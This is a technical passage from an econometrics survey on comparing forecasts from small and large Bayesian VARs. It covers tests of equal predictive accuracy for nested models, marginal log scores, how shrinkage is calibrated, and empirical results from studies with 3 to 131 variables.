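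### Why nesting breaks the normal distribution

Kenneth West worked out the population-level theory in 1996 for models that are not nested, such as one that predicts inflation from unemployment and another that predicts it from money growth. The $t$-ratio is normal in large samples, though its variance generally needs extra terms for estimation error in the coefficients. These terms vanish if the evaluation sample is short relative to the training sample, or if the researcher estimates by least squares and scores by squared error.

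A small VAR is usually nested in a larger one that adds variables to it. If the extra coefficients are zero, the two models would give identical forecasts at their true coefficients, and $d_t$ would be zero at every date. Any observed difference then comes from estimation error, which shrinks as the training sample grows. The numerator and denominator of the $t$-ratio both shrink towards zero, so the usual argument for a normal distribution fails.

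The mean example shows what replaces it. If model 2 averages all the data up to $t$ instead of the last 25 observations, the loss difference is

$$d_{t+1} = y_{t+1}^2 - (y_{t+1} - \bar y_t)^2 = 2y_{t+1}\bar y_t - \bar y_t^2.$$

When $\mu = 0$, the first term has mean zero and the second has mean $-1/t$, the cost of estimating a coefficient that should be zero. In large samples, the sum of the differences from the first origin $R$ to the end of the sample $T$ behaves like

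$$Z_1^2 - Z_2^2 - \ln(T/R),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are standard normal variables with correlation $\sqrt{R/T}$. If half the data precede the first forecast, this sum has a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.41, whether there are 100 forecasts or 10,000. Estimating more unnecessary coefficients lowers the mean further. Normal critical values therefore reject too rarely.

Clark and McCracken derived the corresponding distributions for least-squares regressions with direct forecasts. Iterated VAR forecasts are much harder to analyze, because the squared error four steps ahead is an eighth-degree polynomial in the coefficients. In their 2013 survey of VAR forecast evaluation, they instead obtain critical values from a bootstrap. They fit an autoregression to each variable, simulate datasets in which no variable helps predict another, and rerun the whole evaluation on each one.

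One study evaluated a bootstrap test based on the sum of squared-error differences, using simulated US GDP growth, inflation and Treasury bill rates with 80 initial observations and 80 forecasts. When autoregressions generated the data, the test, with a nominal size of 10%, rejected the null hypothesis in 9.2% to 12.6% of cases. When a VAR generated the data, it detected the VAR's advantage for one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts in 82.6% of cases, compared with 29.4% for the Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values.

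The bootstrap takes a lot of computation for large models. Clark and McCracken used 499 artificial datasets. The evaluation by Bańbura and colleagues estimated each model 407 times, so repeating it on 499 datasets would mean estimating a 131-variable VAR about 203,000 times.

A test from Todd Clark and West takes less computation. It adds the squared gap between the two forecasts to each loss difference. In the mean example, this adds $\bar y_t^2$ and leaves $2y_{t+1}\bar y_t$, which has mean zero when $\mu = 0$. The resulting $t$-ratio is roughly normal. In the VAR simulations with 120 forecasts, the test rejected 8.4% to 11.1% of the time at a nominal 10% level.

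The Clark-West test can favour a larger model even when its MSFE is higher than the smaller model's, so it helps to check the MSFE ratio too. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment*, add that the test's adjustment for estimation noise weakens a safeguard. This noise normally handicaps large models out of sample, which makes a search over many models less likely to produce a spurious winner. They also point out that out-of-sample tests have little power to detect non-zero coefficients, and consider them better suited to questions about forecast accuracy.

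### Why the finite-sample null needs a bounded window

For those questions, the relevant null hypothesis is that the models forecast equally well with their estimated coefficients. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) develop a large-sample theory in which estimation error does not vanish. They use a rolling window of bounded length, so the estimates are as noisy at the end of the evaluation as at the start. The loss differences therefore keep a positive variance even when the models are nested, and their average is approximately normal over a long evaluation sample. The theory places almost no restrictions on the estimator, so it covers Bayesian VARs.

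With an expanding window, the estimation noise shrinks while the bias of the smaller model remains. If $\mu = 0.2$, the two models in the example have the same expected squared error, 1.04, when the training sample has 25 observations. By 100 observations, model 2's has fallen to 1.01 while model 1's is still 1.04, so the models cannot be equally accurate throughout.

A fixed window also bounds the training sample, but the test statistic can then diverge even though the null hypothesis is true. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample to the claim of normality in which this happens with probability 1. In the mean example with $\mu = 0.2$ and 25 training observations, the models tie on average over all possible training samples, but a forecaster with a fixed window has only one such sample. If its average happens to be 0.25, model 2 has an expected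 advantage of 0.0375 at every later date, and the expected $t$-ratio grows from about 0.75 with 100 forecasts to 7.5 with 10,000.

Rolling windows avoid this because they keep drawing new data, but successive windows overlap, which makes the loss differences autocorrelated even for one-step-ahead forecasts. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2020) simulated a rolling mean of ten observations with strongly skewed shocks and 100 forecasts. A test with a nominal size of 5% rejected 16.8% of the time without a correction for autocorrelation and 15.7% with a standard one. Splitting the loss differences into two blocks and applying a $t$-test to the block averages lowered the rate to 5.1%. However, a $t$-test on two averages has a critical value of 12.7, so it will miss many real differences. Using more blocks lowers the critical value.

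Giacomini and White also propose a conditional test, which checks whether information available at the forecast origin, such as whether the economy is in recession, predicts which model will do better. The null hypothesis that it does not is extremely restrictive. Zhu and Timmermann show that, under squared error, this null requires the best possible forecast to lie exactly halfway between the two models' forecasts at every date.

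McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructs an artificial series that meets this condition when one model forecasts zero and the other uses a rolling mean, provided the window length matches the process that generates the data. When he uses a different length, the $t$-test generally rejects well under 25% of the time unless there are 1,000 forecasts. Failing to reject is therefore weak evidence that neither model has an advantage in recessions.

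### The gap for expanding windows

Many VAR studies use expanding windows. Clark and McCracken's 2013 survey found no theoretically justified test of equal finite-sample accuracy for these windows, but in their simulations the Diebold-Mariano test with normal critical values seemed to behave acceptably. When autoregressions generated the data and the nominal size was 10%, the test rejected equal accuracy 0.0% to 3.8% of the time with 120 forecasts and 1.3% to 8.8% of the time with 40. The log-score version rejected it 0.1% to 3.2% of the time with 120 forecasts. Rolling windows gave similar results.

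These rates do not measure the test's size under the finite-sample null, which is that the VAR and the autoregression are equally accurate after estimation. The simulated data came from autoregressions, so the autoregressions should forecast better than the VAR, and a one-sided test in favour of the VAR should rarely reject. Clark and McCracken had no easy way to simulate data that satisfy this null, and they call the evidence only weakly suggestive.

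Clark and McCracken's 2011 survey does impose equal finite-sample accuracy, but in simpler regressions. In one experiment, based on US inflation and an index of economic activity, the models forecast eight quarters ahead with an expanding window that starts with 80 observations. With 20 forecasts and a common estimator of the long-run variance, the test rejected equal accuracy 27.0% of the time at a nominal 10% level. With 80 forecasts the rate was 14.3%, and the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction reduced it to 12.2%. The main difficulty here seems to be estimating the long-run variance from few overlapping forecasts. At shorter horizons, they report that the test tends to reject slightly too rarely, and that expanding windows do a little better than rolling ones.

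They also describe a bootstrap that does allow expanding windows. It chooses the extra coefficients so that their expected benefit equals the expected cost of estimating them, on average over the evaluation sample. In the mean example, with 80 initial observations and 80 forecasts, this requires

$$\mu^2 = \frac{\ln 2}{80}, \quad \text{or } \mu \approx 0.093.$$

The method then simulates data with these coefficients to find critical values. Clark and McCracken proved it valid for nested least-squares regressions with direct forecasts when either the larger model has one extra predictor, or forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant. Neither case covers an iterated Bayesian VAR with hundreds of extra coefficients.

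Zhu and Timmermann later showed that normal critical values cannot be proved valid in general. In their example, the series is pure noise around zero. One forecaster uses the average of all past data and the other forecasts $1/\sqrt{t}$. Both have an expected squared error of $1 + 1/t$, so they are equally accurate at every date, but the test statistic is not normal even in an infinite sample. A nominal 5% test rejects 15.8% of the time if half the data precede the first forecast, and 24.7% if only a twentieth do. These rates do not carry over to VARs, because nobody would forecast $1/\sqrt{t}$ in practice. But a proof for VARs would need conditions that exclude such cases, and a $t$-ratio just above 1.96 in an expanding-window study is weak evidence that one model forecasts better than another.

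Most of the theory assumes stationary data, but many large VARs are in levels. The theory also usually assumes a small, fixed number of coefficients. Clark and McCracken argue that population-level theory can extend to Bayesian estimates because the prior's influence disappears as the sample grows, but this poorly describes a model with 1,704 coefficients per equation and 120 observations. They cite work by Gray Calhoun that lets the number of coefficients grow with the sample, using a fixed window. Under his approach, the difference in MSFE is normally distributed around its finite-sample expectation, but only if the number of forecasts is small relative to the square root of the sample size. With 792 months of data, that square root is about 28, while a typical monthly evaluation has hundreds of forecasts.

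A forecaster who has to pick a model may not need a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Kunst (2018) observes that adding Diebold-Mariano tests to expanding-window comparisons tends to increase support for the simpler model, and questions whether this caution improves forecasts.

### Comparing many models and horizons

A study that compares 20 models with a benchmark, using independent tests at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection if all the models are equally good. Halbert White's Reality Check, from 2000, tests the best model while allowing for the search. Its null hypothesis is that no model beats the benchmark:

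$$H_0: \max_k E(d_k) \le 0,$$

where $d_k$ is the benchmark's loss minus that of model $k$. The method resamples the loss differences many times to see how large the best average would be by chance. Related tests allow for a search over split dates or window lengths.

Including very poor models can make the Reality Check too conservative. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability (SPA) has more power because it divides each model's average improvement over the benchmark by its standard error and limits the influence of clearly worse models.

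Neither method solves the nesting problem. In simulations with 17 and 128 models, Clark and McCracken found that White's bootstrap rejected too rarely for nested models under the population null. In the same simulations, a bootstrap that re-estimated the models on artificial data had rejection rates close to the nominal size.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, needs no benchmark. The procedure starts by testing whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the researcher removes the worst model and repeats the test on the rest. The remaining models form the confidence set. In large samples, it contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When the data are uninformative, the set may contain nearly every model. In a comparison of VARs with 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables, for example, the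 procedure might eliminate only the smallest.

A table with 20 variables and 12 horizons contains 240 tests. If the two models were always equally accurate and the tests had the right size, about 12 of them would reject at the 5% level. Forecast errors at neighbouring horizons share shocks, so these false rejections tend to come in clusters that look like a systematic advantage for one model.

In 2021, Rogier Quaedvlieg proposed two tests that compare forecasts jointly across several horizons. The first tests whether one model is better at every horizon, using the smallest standardised loss difference across horizons. The second uses a weighted average of the differences, so large gains at some horizons can offset losses at others. A large VAR that forecasts better up to six months ahead and slightly worse at 12 months could pass the second test but not the first. The researcher should fix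 the weights in advance, since they determine how much each horizon counts.

### Why Bayesian studies often omit tests

Clark and McCracken note that VAR studies increasingly report significance tests, sometimes with a warning that the theory behind them may not apply. Many Bayesian authors still report only differences in log scores. They argue that a difference in cumulative one-step joint log scores is a log Bayes factor, so it already measures the evidence for one model over the other. It requires no null hypothesis or distribution over hypothetical samples. Nested models cause no special difficulty, because each predictive density accounts for uncertainty about the extra coefficients. On a scale that Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed in 1995, a lead of more than 5 log points is very strong evidence.

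The Bayes factor and the Amisano-Giacomini test can lead to very different conclusions. In the earlier example with two inflation forecasts, the sharper density led by 7.1 log points after 39 ordinary quarters and one outcome of 4, a Bayes factor of about 1,200 to 1. The test's $t$-ratio for the same 40 scores is about 1.3, because the single bad quarter makes the standard error large. If one of the 39 ordinary quarters had also produced an outcome of 4, the lead would have shrunk to 1.5 log points and the Bayes factor to about 4 to 1.

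The Bayes factor measures the relative support for two fully specified models. If both have the wrong tails, it can strongly favour one that forecasts badly in the next crisis, and the $t$-ratio gives some warning of this. The Bayesian argument also does not apply to scores whose sums are not log Bayes factors, such as those from rolling windows or multi-step forecasts. Authors who report such scores without a test need another way to show that a model's lead is not due to a few dates, such as a plot of the cumulative score difference.

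## Making models of different size comparable

To test whether a 20-variable VAR forecasts better than a 3-variable one, a researcher has to score both on the same target variables, usually a few that every model contains, such as output, inflation and an interest rate. Each model also needs an amount of shrinkage that suits its size. Otherwise, one model may score worse only because its prior was badly chosen.

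### Why joint log scores are not comparable

Squared errors are easy to compare across models of different size, because each refers to a single variable. Bańbura and colleagues divide each MSFE by that of a random walk with drift. This is each model's forecast at $\lambda = 0$, so all four of their models have the same benchmark.

A joint log score covers every variable in the model, and its level depends on how many there are and on their units. If a variable is normal with standard deviation $s$ and the model has the right density for it, the expected log score is

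$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) - \ln s \approx -1.42 - \ln s.$$

Each additional independent variable with unit variance lowers the expected joint score by 1.42. If a 3-variable and a 20-variable model of such variables both have the correct density, their expected joint scores are −4.26 and −28.38 per period. The larger model appears 24 log points worse, although both models give identical forecasts of the three variables they share.

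Now suppose the other 17 variables are growth rates in percent, and the researcher re-expresses them as fractions. Each standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01, which raises each variable's log score by $\ln 100$, or about 4.61. The larger model's expected joint score becomes 49.9, and it appears to be 54 log points better, although only the units of its forecasts have changed.

The log marginal likelihood has the same defect because it is a sum of one-step joint log scores. Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models*, point out that changing the variables can raise or lower a model's overall fit while its forecasts of the variable of interest stay the same. For example, two models might each add one variable to the target. Neither added variable helps to predict the target, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation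 of 0.5. Over 100 periods, the second model's expected log marginal likelihood is higher by $100 \ln 2$, or about 69, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about $10^{30}$ in favour of a model that forecasts the target no better.

### The marginal log score

The remedy is to score only the density of the target variables. Split the outcome into targets $y_1$ and other variables $y_2$. Integrating out the others leaves the marginal density of the targets:

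$$\int p(y_1, y_2)\,dy_2 = p(y_1)\int p(y_2 \mid y_1)\,dy_2 = p(y_1).$$

For a normal density this takes no integration in practice. Let $\mu$ and $V$ be the predictive mean and covariance matrix of all $n$ variables, and let $J$ be a matrix of zeros and ones that picks out the $q$ targets. The targets are normal with mean $J\mu$ and covariance matrix $JVJ'$, so the researcher simply drops the rows and columns of the other variables. With $e = J(y - \mu)$, the marginal log score is

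$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[q\ln(2\pi) + \ln|JVJ'| + e'(JVJ')^{-1}e\right].$$

The other variables still affect the score because their lags help determine $\mu$ and $V$. A 20-variable model scores better than a 3-variable one if those lags improve the forecasts of the three targets, and worse if they mainly add noise.

The researcher must remove the rows and columns of the non-target variables from $V$ before inverting it. Removing them from $V^{-1}$ instead gives the density of the targets conditional on the outcomes of the other variables, which nobody knows at the forecast origin. With two variables of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, this mistake would reduce the target's variance from 1 to 0.36.

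With the conjugate prior, the one-step density is Student-t instead of normal, and a similar rule applies. Ding and Karlsson (2012), in *Model averaging and variable selection in VAR models*, show that the target block of $\Sigma$ also has an inverse Wishart distribution. Its scale matrix consists of the target rows and columns of the original scale matrix, and its degrees of freedom fall by the number of dropped variables. The resulting Student-t density for the targets has the same degrees of freedom as the density for all the variables.

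For forecasts several steps ahead, the researcher again averages conditional densities over the posterior draws. Andersson and Karlsson select the target variables from each draw before averaging. If draw $i$ implies a normal density with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $V_i$ for all the variables, it contributes a normal density with mean $J\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $JV_iJ'$ to the average. If only simulated paths are available, the researcher keeps the columns for the targets and fits a normal or kernel density to them.

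Warne, Coenen and Christoffel, in *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models*, extend the idea beyond VARs. They treat the outcomes of the non-target variables as missing observations and handle them by modifying the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for updating forecasts as data arrive. This makes it possible to compare a VAR with a structural model of the economy on the same target variables.

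Andersson and Karlsson used simulations to test whether marginal scores can identify a useful predictor. The target depended on one other variable, and they weighted 42 candidate models by their marginal predictive likelihoods. With one-step scores, models that included the relevant variable received 79% of the weight after 30 periods and 92% after 70. No irrelevant variable received more than 17%. With eight-step scores, the relevant variable received only about 30%, while an irrelevant one received up to 20%. Long-horizon marginal scores are therefore a weak guide to whether added variables help.

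*Bayesian estimation of large dimensional time varying VARs using copulas* (2019) estimates models with 3, 7 and 12 US variables and re-scores them on the three variables they share (real GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate). The table shows the sums of log scores for two of the paper's models. A VARMA is a VAR that also includes lagged shocks.

| Model | 3 variables | 7 variables | 12 variables |
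|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, 4 lags | −183.1 | −184.2 | −189.0 |
| VARMA, 4 lags of each kind | −180.5 | −180.2 | −180.0 |

Only the VARMA improves, by 0.5 log points over the whole evaluation. The ordinary VAR loses 5.9 points as it grows from 3 to 12 variables. The paper nevertheless presents its results as strengthening the case for large VARs.

*Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) likewise scores VARs with 3, 7 and 15 variables on the joint density of GDP growth, inflation and a short-term interest rate. It calls the cumulative differences in these scores log predictive Bayes factors, but sums of marginal scores from larger models are not log Bayes factors. Andersson and Karlsson similarly do not regard their own weights as strict posterior probabilities.

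Ding and Karlsson also propose summing the one-step marginal scores from the first observation. This uses the whole sample, and the sum has an explicit formula under the conjugate prior. Starting the sum after a training period is safer when comparing models of different size, because the prior's influence fades more slowly in a large VAR.

### Matching the small model's fit

Scoring the right variables does not help if the larger model overfits, and a value of $\lambda$ that works for 3 variables is too loose for 131. If all the regressors are uncorrelated and have the same variance as the shocks, a prior with 13 lags implies that past values contribute about $1.57\,n\lambda^2$ times the shock's variance to the variance of each forecast, leaving aside the prior mean. At $\lambda = 0.2$ this multiple is 0.19 for 3 variables, 1.3 for 20 and 8.2 for 131. Few economists would expect the predictable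 movements around a random walk to have eight times the variance of the shocks.

Bańbura and colleagues tie $\lambda$ to the model's size by holding the in-sample fit constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the 3-variable VAR by least squares on January 1960 to December 1969.
2. For each of its three variables, divide the mean squared one-step error in this sample by that of the $\lambda = 0$ model. The average of the three ratios is the target fit.
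3. For each larger model, search over a grid for the $\lambda$ that brings the same average, for the same three variables, closest to the target.
4. Keep that $\lambda$ for every forecast from 1971 to 2003.

In symbols, the tightness for model $m$ is

$$\lambda_m = \arg\min_\lambda \left|\,\mathrm{Fit} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\mathrm{msfe}_i^{(\lambda, m)}}{\mathrm{msfe}_i^{(0)}}\right|,$$

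where the lower-case msfe is an in-sample error, unlike the MSFE of the evaluation itself. The calibration sample is ten years long, like the later rolling windows, so the balance between the prior and the data stays roughly the same.

| Variables | Contents | $\lambda$ | $n\lambda^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Employment, consumer prices, federal funds rate | ∞ | ∞ |
| 7 | Adds commodity prices, two measures of bank reserves and the M2 money stock | 0.262 | 0.48 |
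| 20 | Adds 13 series, including income, consumption, industrial production, unemployment, housing starts, wages, stock prices and the exchange rate | 0.108 | 0.23 |
| 131 | Adds sectoral data, surveys and more financial series | 0.035 | 0.16 |

$\lambda^2$ falls by a factor of 56 as the model grows from 7 to 131 variables. Bańbura and colleagues rely on theoretical work by Christine De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin, which shows that heavy shrinkage can still preserve the information that many series have in common. Suppose $n$ series with the same scale all move one for one with the business cycle. The forecast's response to last month's cycle is the sum of $n$ coefficients, and its prior variance is $n\lambda^2$, which falls only by a factor of three in the table. The prior therefore suppresses movements peculiar to one series much more than movements that all the series share.

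The rule favours the larger models in one respect, because their $\lambda$ is finite while the 3-variable VAR has no shrinkage. When Bańbura and colleagues let the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, choose the 3-variable VAR's lags, its one-month MSFE for employment fell from 1.14 to 0.73 times the random walk's. Part of any advantage the larger models have over this benchmark therefore comes from its overfitting. A fairer benchmark would have its own prior or fewer lags.

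The target fit is also partly noise. The first 13 months supply the lags, which leaves 107 months for the calibration. In the textbook regression, 40 useless coefficients would lower the mean squared error in those months to 0.63 times the shock variance. The calibration then sets the larger models' shrinkage to match a fit that includes this spurious component, and forecasting may require more or less shrinkage than that. Bańbura and colleagues tried other target fits and report qualitatively similar results as long as the fit was not below 50%. Their ranking is therefore less likely to depend on the exact target, though all the calibrations use the 1960s.

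### Other rules for the tightness

Maximising the marginal likelihood, as Carriero and colleagues do, gives every model a prior suited to its data. Marginal likelihoods for different values of $\lambda$ are comparable within one model because the variables are the same, but they measure the fit of all the variables. In a 20-variable VAR with three targets, the choice of $\lambda$ therefore also depends on the fit of the other 17 variables. If a looser prior lowers the fit of each target by 0.01 log points a month but raises that of each other variable by 0.002, maximising the marginal likelihood will select the looser prior. This conflict cannot arise in a VAR that contains only the three targets.

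The criterion also measures only one-step-ahead forecast performance. The criterion of González-Casasús and Schorfheide avoids both problems, because it is specific to the forecast horizon and its loss function has weights that can emphasise the target variables.

Even with the right criterion, the data may do little to determine the exact tightness. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) maximises the marginal likelihood over two parameters, the overall tightness and an extra factor for other variables' lags. The marginal likelihood has a ridge along which one parameter can rise as the other falls. In two of the paper's three systems, any overall tightness between 0.15 and 0.3 keeps the marginal likelihood within a factor of ten of its maximum.

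Domenico Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri deal with this uncertainty by giving $\lambda$ a prior of its own. The posterior for $\lambda$ is then proportional to the marginal likelihood times this prior, and the predictive density averages over the plausible values of $\lambda$. A common choice of prior is a gamma distribution with mode 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. Using it for every model size favours loose priors in large VARs only slightly, because its density at 0.05 is about two-thirds of its density at 0.2, a difference that the marginal likelihood easily outweighs. The weight that the marginal likelihood gives to non-target variables is a more serious problem, and this method shares it.

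Berg and Henzel (2014), in *Point and Density Forecasts for the Euro Area Using Bayesian VARs*, applied all three rules to the same data. They forecast euro-area inflation and GDP growth from 1991 to 2011, using 22 quarterly series and rolling windows of 15 years. Their smaller systems contain the two targets plus one or three factors that summarise the remaining series, so every system draws on the same information. In comparisons like that of Bańbura and colleagues, the amount of information changes along with the number of coefficients. The table gives the average $\lambda$ and the average log score for inflation one quarter ahead.

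| Rule | $\lambda$, 3 variables | $\lambda$, 5 variables | $\lambda$, 22 variables | Log score, 3 variables | Log score, 22 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the fit | 0.328 | 0.105 | 0.052 | −1.59 | −1.68 |
| Maximise the marginal likelihood | 0.356 | 0.316 | 0.218 | −1.62 | −1.87 |
| Prior on $\lambda$ | 0.367 | 0.314 | 0.264 | −1.61 | −1.70 |

The rules give nearly the same $\lambda$ for the smallest system but very different values for the largest. From 3 to 22 variables, $\lambda$ falls by a factor of 6.3 under fit-matching, but only by factors of 1.6 and 1.4 under the second and third rules. Part of the difference arises because the second rule also set the number of lags, usually to one or two instead of four, and the third also estimated other parameters of the prior.

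The choice of rule hardly mattered for point forecasts. One quarter ahead, the 22-variable VAR had a root mean squared error of 0.25 or 0.26 for inflation and 0.44 or 0.45 for GDP growth, depending on the rule. The choice mattered more for the densities. The small system's lead for inflation was 0.09 log points per quarter under fit-matching and under the prior on $\lambda$, but 0.25 when the tightness was chosen by marginal likelihood.

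With an expanding window, the fit-matched 22-variable VAR had the best log score for inflation at both horizons, while the versions with the other two rules still did worse than most competitors. Berg and Henzel conclude that the more elaborate rules do not generally improve on fit-matching. However, a calibration test rejected the fit-matched large VAR's densities for inflation, but not those of the version with a prior on $\lambda$.

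A researcher can also choose $\lambda$ by past forecast accuracy, as Litterman and others did in early work with the Minnesota prior. Scoring forecasts of the target variables alone avoids the conflict with non-target variables, but the tuning period uses up data. Andersson and Karlsson cite simulations suggesting that about 70% of the data should be used to evaluate forecasts. With 200 quarters, that leaves 60 for the initial training sample, which is very few for a 20-variable VAR.

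Tuning by log score is also vulnerable to outliers, since one extreme quarter can determine $\lambda$ for all later forecasts. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026) compares two ways of estimating the score when choosing Minnesota-prior hyperparameters for a US VAR. Berg and Henzel used past log scores to set the weights for averaging many 3-variable VARs, though they did not tune $\lambda$ by past accuracy. These weights did no better overall than equal ones.

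However it is chosen, a single shrinkage parameter may suit some model sizes better than others. Koop also tried a prior that uses the data to determine which coefficients to shrink almost to zero. Roughly, it worked best where small VARs were adequate, while Minnesota priors worked best where medium or large VARs were needed to forecast well. Comparing all sizes under only one of these priors could therefore favor some sizes over others.

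### What else must match

A few other settings can produce a difference in scores that has nothing to do with the number of variables:

- **Lags.** Bańbura and colleagues found qualitatively the same results with six lags as with 13. A common number still burdens an unshrunk model most, so applying the same selection rule to every model may be fairer.
- **Volatility specification.** In *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022), adding a common volatility factor to a 30-variable VAR raised its log marginal likelihood by about 760. Giving each variable its own volatility process added another 642. A large VAR with constant variances should not face a small one with stochastic volatility.
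- **Training dates.** If one of the added series starts in 1975, the small model should start then too, even though it could use older data. The window scheme must also be the same. Berg and Henzel found some evidence that an expanding window helped the densities of their large VARs more than those of other models.
- **Evaluation dates.** Every model needs a score for the same periods at each horizon, because leaving one crisis quarter out of one model's average can reverse a ranking.

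## Whether larger VARs forecast better

In the early US comparisons, point forecasts improve as a VAR grows from 3 to about 20 variables and change much less beyond that. Density forecasts do not always follow this pattern. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in point forecasts comes from the added variables, because the small models often have less shrinkage than the large ones.

### From 3 to 131 variables

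Bańbura and colleagues evaluated forecasts from their four models from 1971 to 2003, re-estimating the models every month on the latest ten years of data. The table gives the MSFEs for employment and consumer prices, divided by those of a random walk with drift. The fit-matching rule set the tightness of each model and left the 3-variable VAR with no shrinkage. The third column shows the same VAR with the number of lags chosen by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead of fixed at 13.

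| Target and horizon | 3 variables, 13 lags | 3 variables, BIC lags | 7 variables | 20 variables | 131 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1 month | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Employment, 3 months | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Employment, 6 months | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Employment, 12 months | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Prices, 1 month | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
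| Prices, 3 months | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Prices, 6 months | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prices, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

With 13 lags in every model, the one-month MSFE for employment falls from 1.14 in the smallest model to 0.67, 0.54 and 0.46 in successively larger ones. The 20-variable model gives 88% of the total reduction at this horizon and 67% to 77% at the longer ones. For prices, it gives at least 92% at every horizon. Bańbura and colleagues conclude that forecasters need little sectoral information beyond the 20 main aggregates. They also report that an expanding window gives qualitatively the same results.

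The plateau in forecast accuracy at 20 variables is less clear for employment than for prices. Going from 20 to 131 variables lowers the MSFE for employment by another 15% one month ahead and by about 25% at three and six months. The extra series include sectoral data and business surveys, which may contain early signs of a turn in the labour market. The published tables have no significance tests, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

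### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline

Choosing the 3-variable VAR's lags by BIC closes 60% of the gap in relative MSFE between it and the 131-variable model for employment one month ahead, and 87% of the gap for prices. For the federal funds rate, it lowers the relative MSFE from 1.86 to 0.99, closing 78% of the gap.

Larger models still forecast better than this improved baseline. The 20-variable model's MSFE for employment is 25% to 33% lower, depending on the horizon, and its MSFE for prices is 9% to 22% lower. Using fewer lags does not always help the small model. It raises the 12-month MSFE for employment from 1.02 to 1.15, perhaps because a model with few lags misses slow movements that matter a year ahead.

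Least squares can forecast very badly without a prior or a limit on the lags. In the seven-variable model with 13 lags, its relative MSFE is 7.56 for employment one month ahead and 47.1 for the federal funds rate a year ahead. Choosing the lags by BIC lowers these to 0.76 and 1.62. With BIC lags, least squares also forecasts employment 12 months ahead better (0.82) than the Bayesian models with seven variables (1.21) and 20 variables (0.86). The plain Minnesota prior seems to hurt the Bayesian models at that horizon.

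### The interest rate and the sum-of-coefficients prior

Bańbura and colleagues address this problem with an additional prior on the sum of the coefficients. The VAR can be written as

$$\Delta y_t = c - \Pi y_{t-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{p-1} B_k\,\Delta y_{t-k} + u_t, \qquad \Pi = I - \sum_{k=1}^{p} A_k,$$

where $\Delta y_t$ is the change in $y_t$. If $\Pi = 0$, the levels drop out and the model becomes a VAR in changes. The additional prior pulls $\Pi$ towards zero without forcing it there. It is one of the two additions that Carriero and colleagues used in their levels model. The table gives the relative MSFEs for the federal funds rate without and with this prior.

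| Horizon | 7 variables, without | 7 variables, with | 20 variables, without | 20 variables, with | 131 variables, without | 131 variables, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 3 months | 1.07 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 6 months | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 0.92 |
| 12 months | 1.71 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 0.93 | 1.93 | 0.92 |

Without the additional prior, no model beats the random walk at forecasting the interest rate more than three months ahead, and at 12 months the 131-variable model is much worse than the 20-variable one. With the additional prior, both models beat the random walk at every horizon and are almost equally accurate. A researcher who tried only the plain Minnesota prior would have concluded that 131 variables are too many for forecasting the rate a year ahead.

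For employment, the prior narrows the differences in accuracy between model sizes. The 12-month MSFE falls from 1.21 to 0.65 with seven variables, from 0.86 to 0.60 with 20 and from 0.78 to 0.50 with 131. The seven-variable model therefore forecast much worse than the 20-variable one mainly because of its prior.

The additional prior does not change the 3-variable model's results, because Bańbura and colleagues tie the prior's strength to $\lambda$, which is infinite in that model. Comparing larger models with the 3-variable model therefore mixes the effect of size with the effects of two priors. Comparing 7 with 20 variables isolates the effect of size better, and the gain a year ahead is 42% for the interest rate, 22% for prices and 8% for employment.

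### Small models with better priors

Koop made the comparison fairer to the small model by trying up to seven priors at each size. Three are versions of the Minnesota prior. The other four use the data to decide which coefficients to shrink almost to zero, but they require too much computation for the largest models. The forecasts cover US GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from the end of 1969 to 2008, using models with 3, 20, 40 and 168 quarterly series. All series are in stationary form, so the targets are GDP growth, the change in inflation and the change in the interest rate.

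The table shows MSFEs relative to a random walk for ten-year rolling windows. The third column is for the best 3-variable model, and the last is for the best of all the larger models.

| Target and horizon | 3 variables, no shrinkage | 3 variables, best prior | Larger model, best prior (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, 1 quarter | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.53 (40) |
| Prices, 1 quarter | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.30 (40) |
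| Interest rate, 1 quarter | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.51 (20) |
| GDP, 4 quarters | 1.13 | 0.63 | 0.53 (168) |
| Prices, 4 quarters | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.51 (168) |
| Interest rate, 4 quarters | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.56 (40) |

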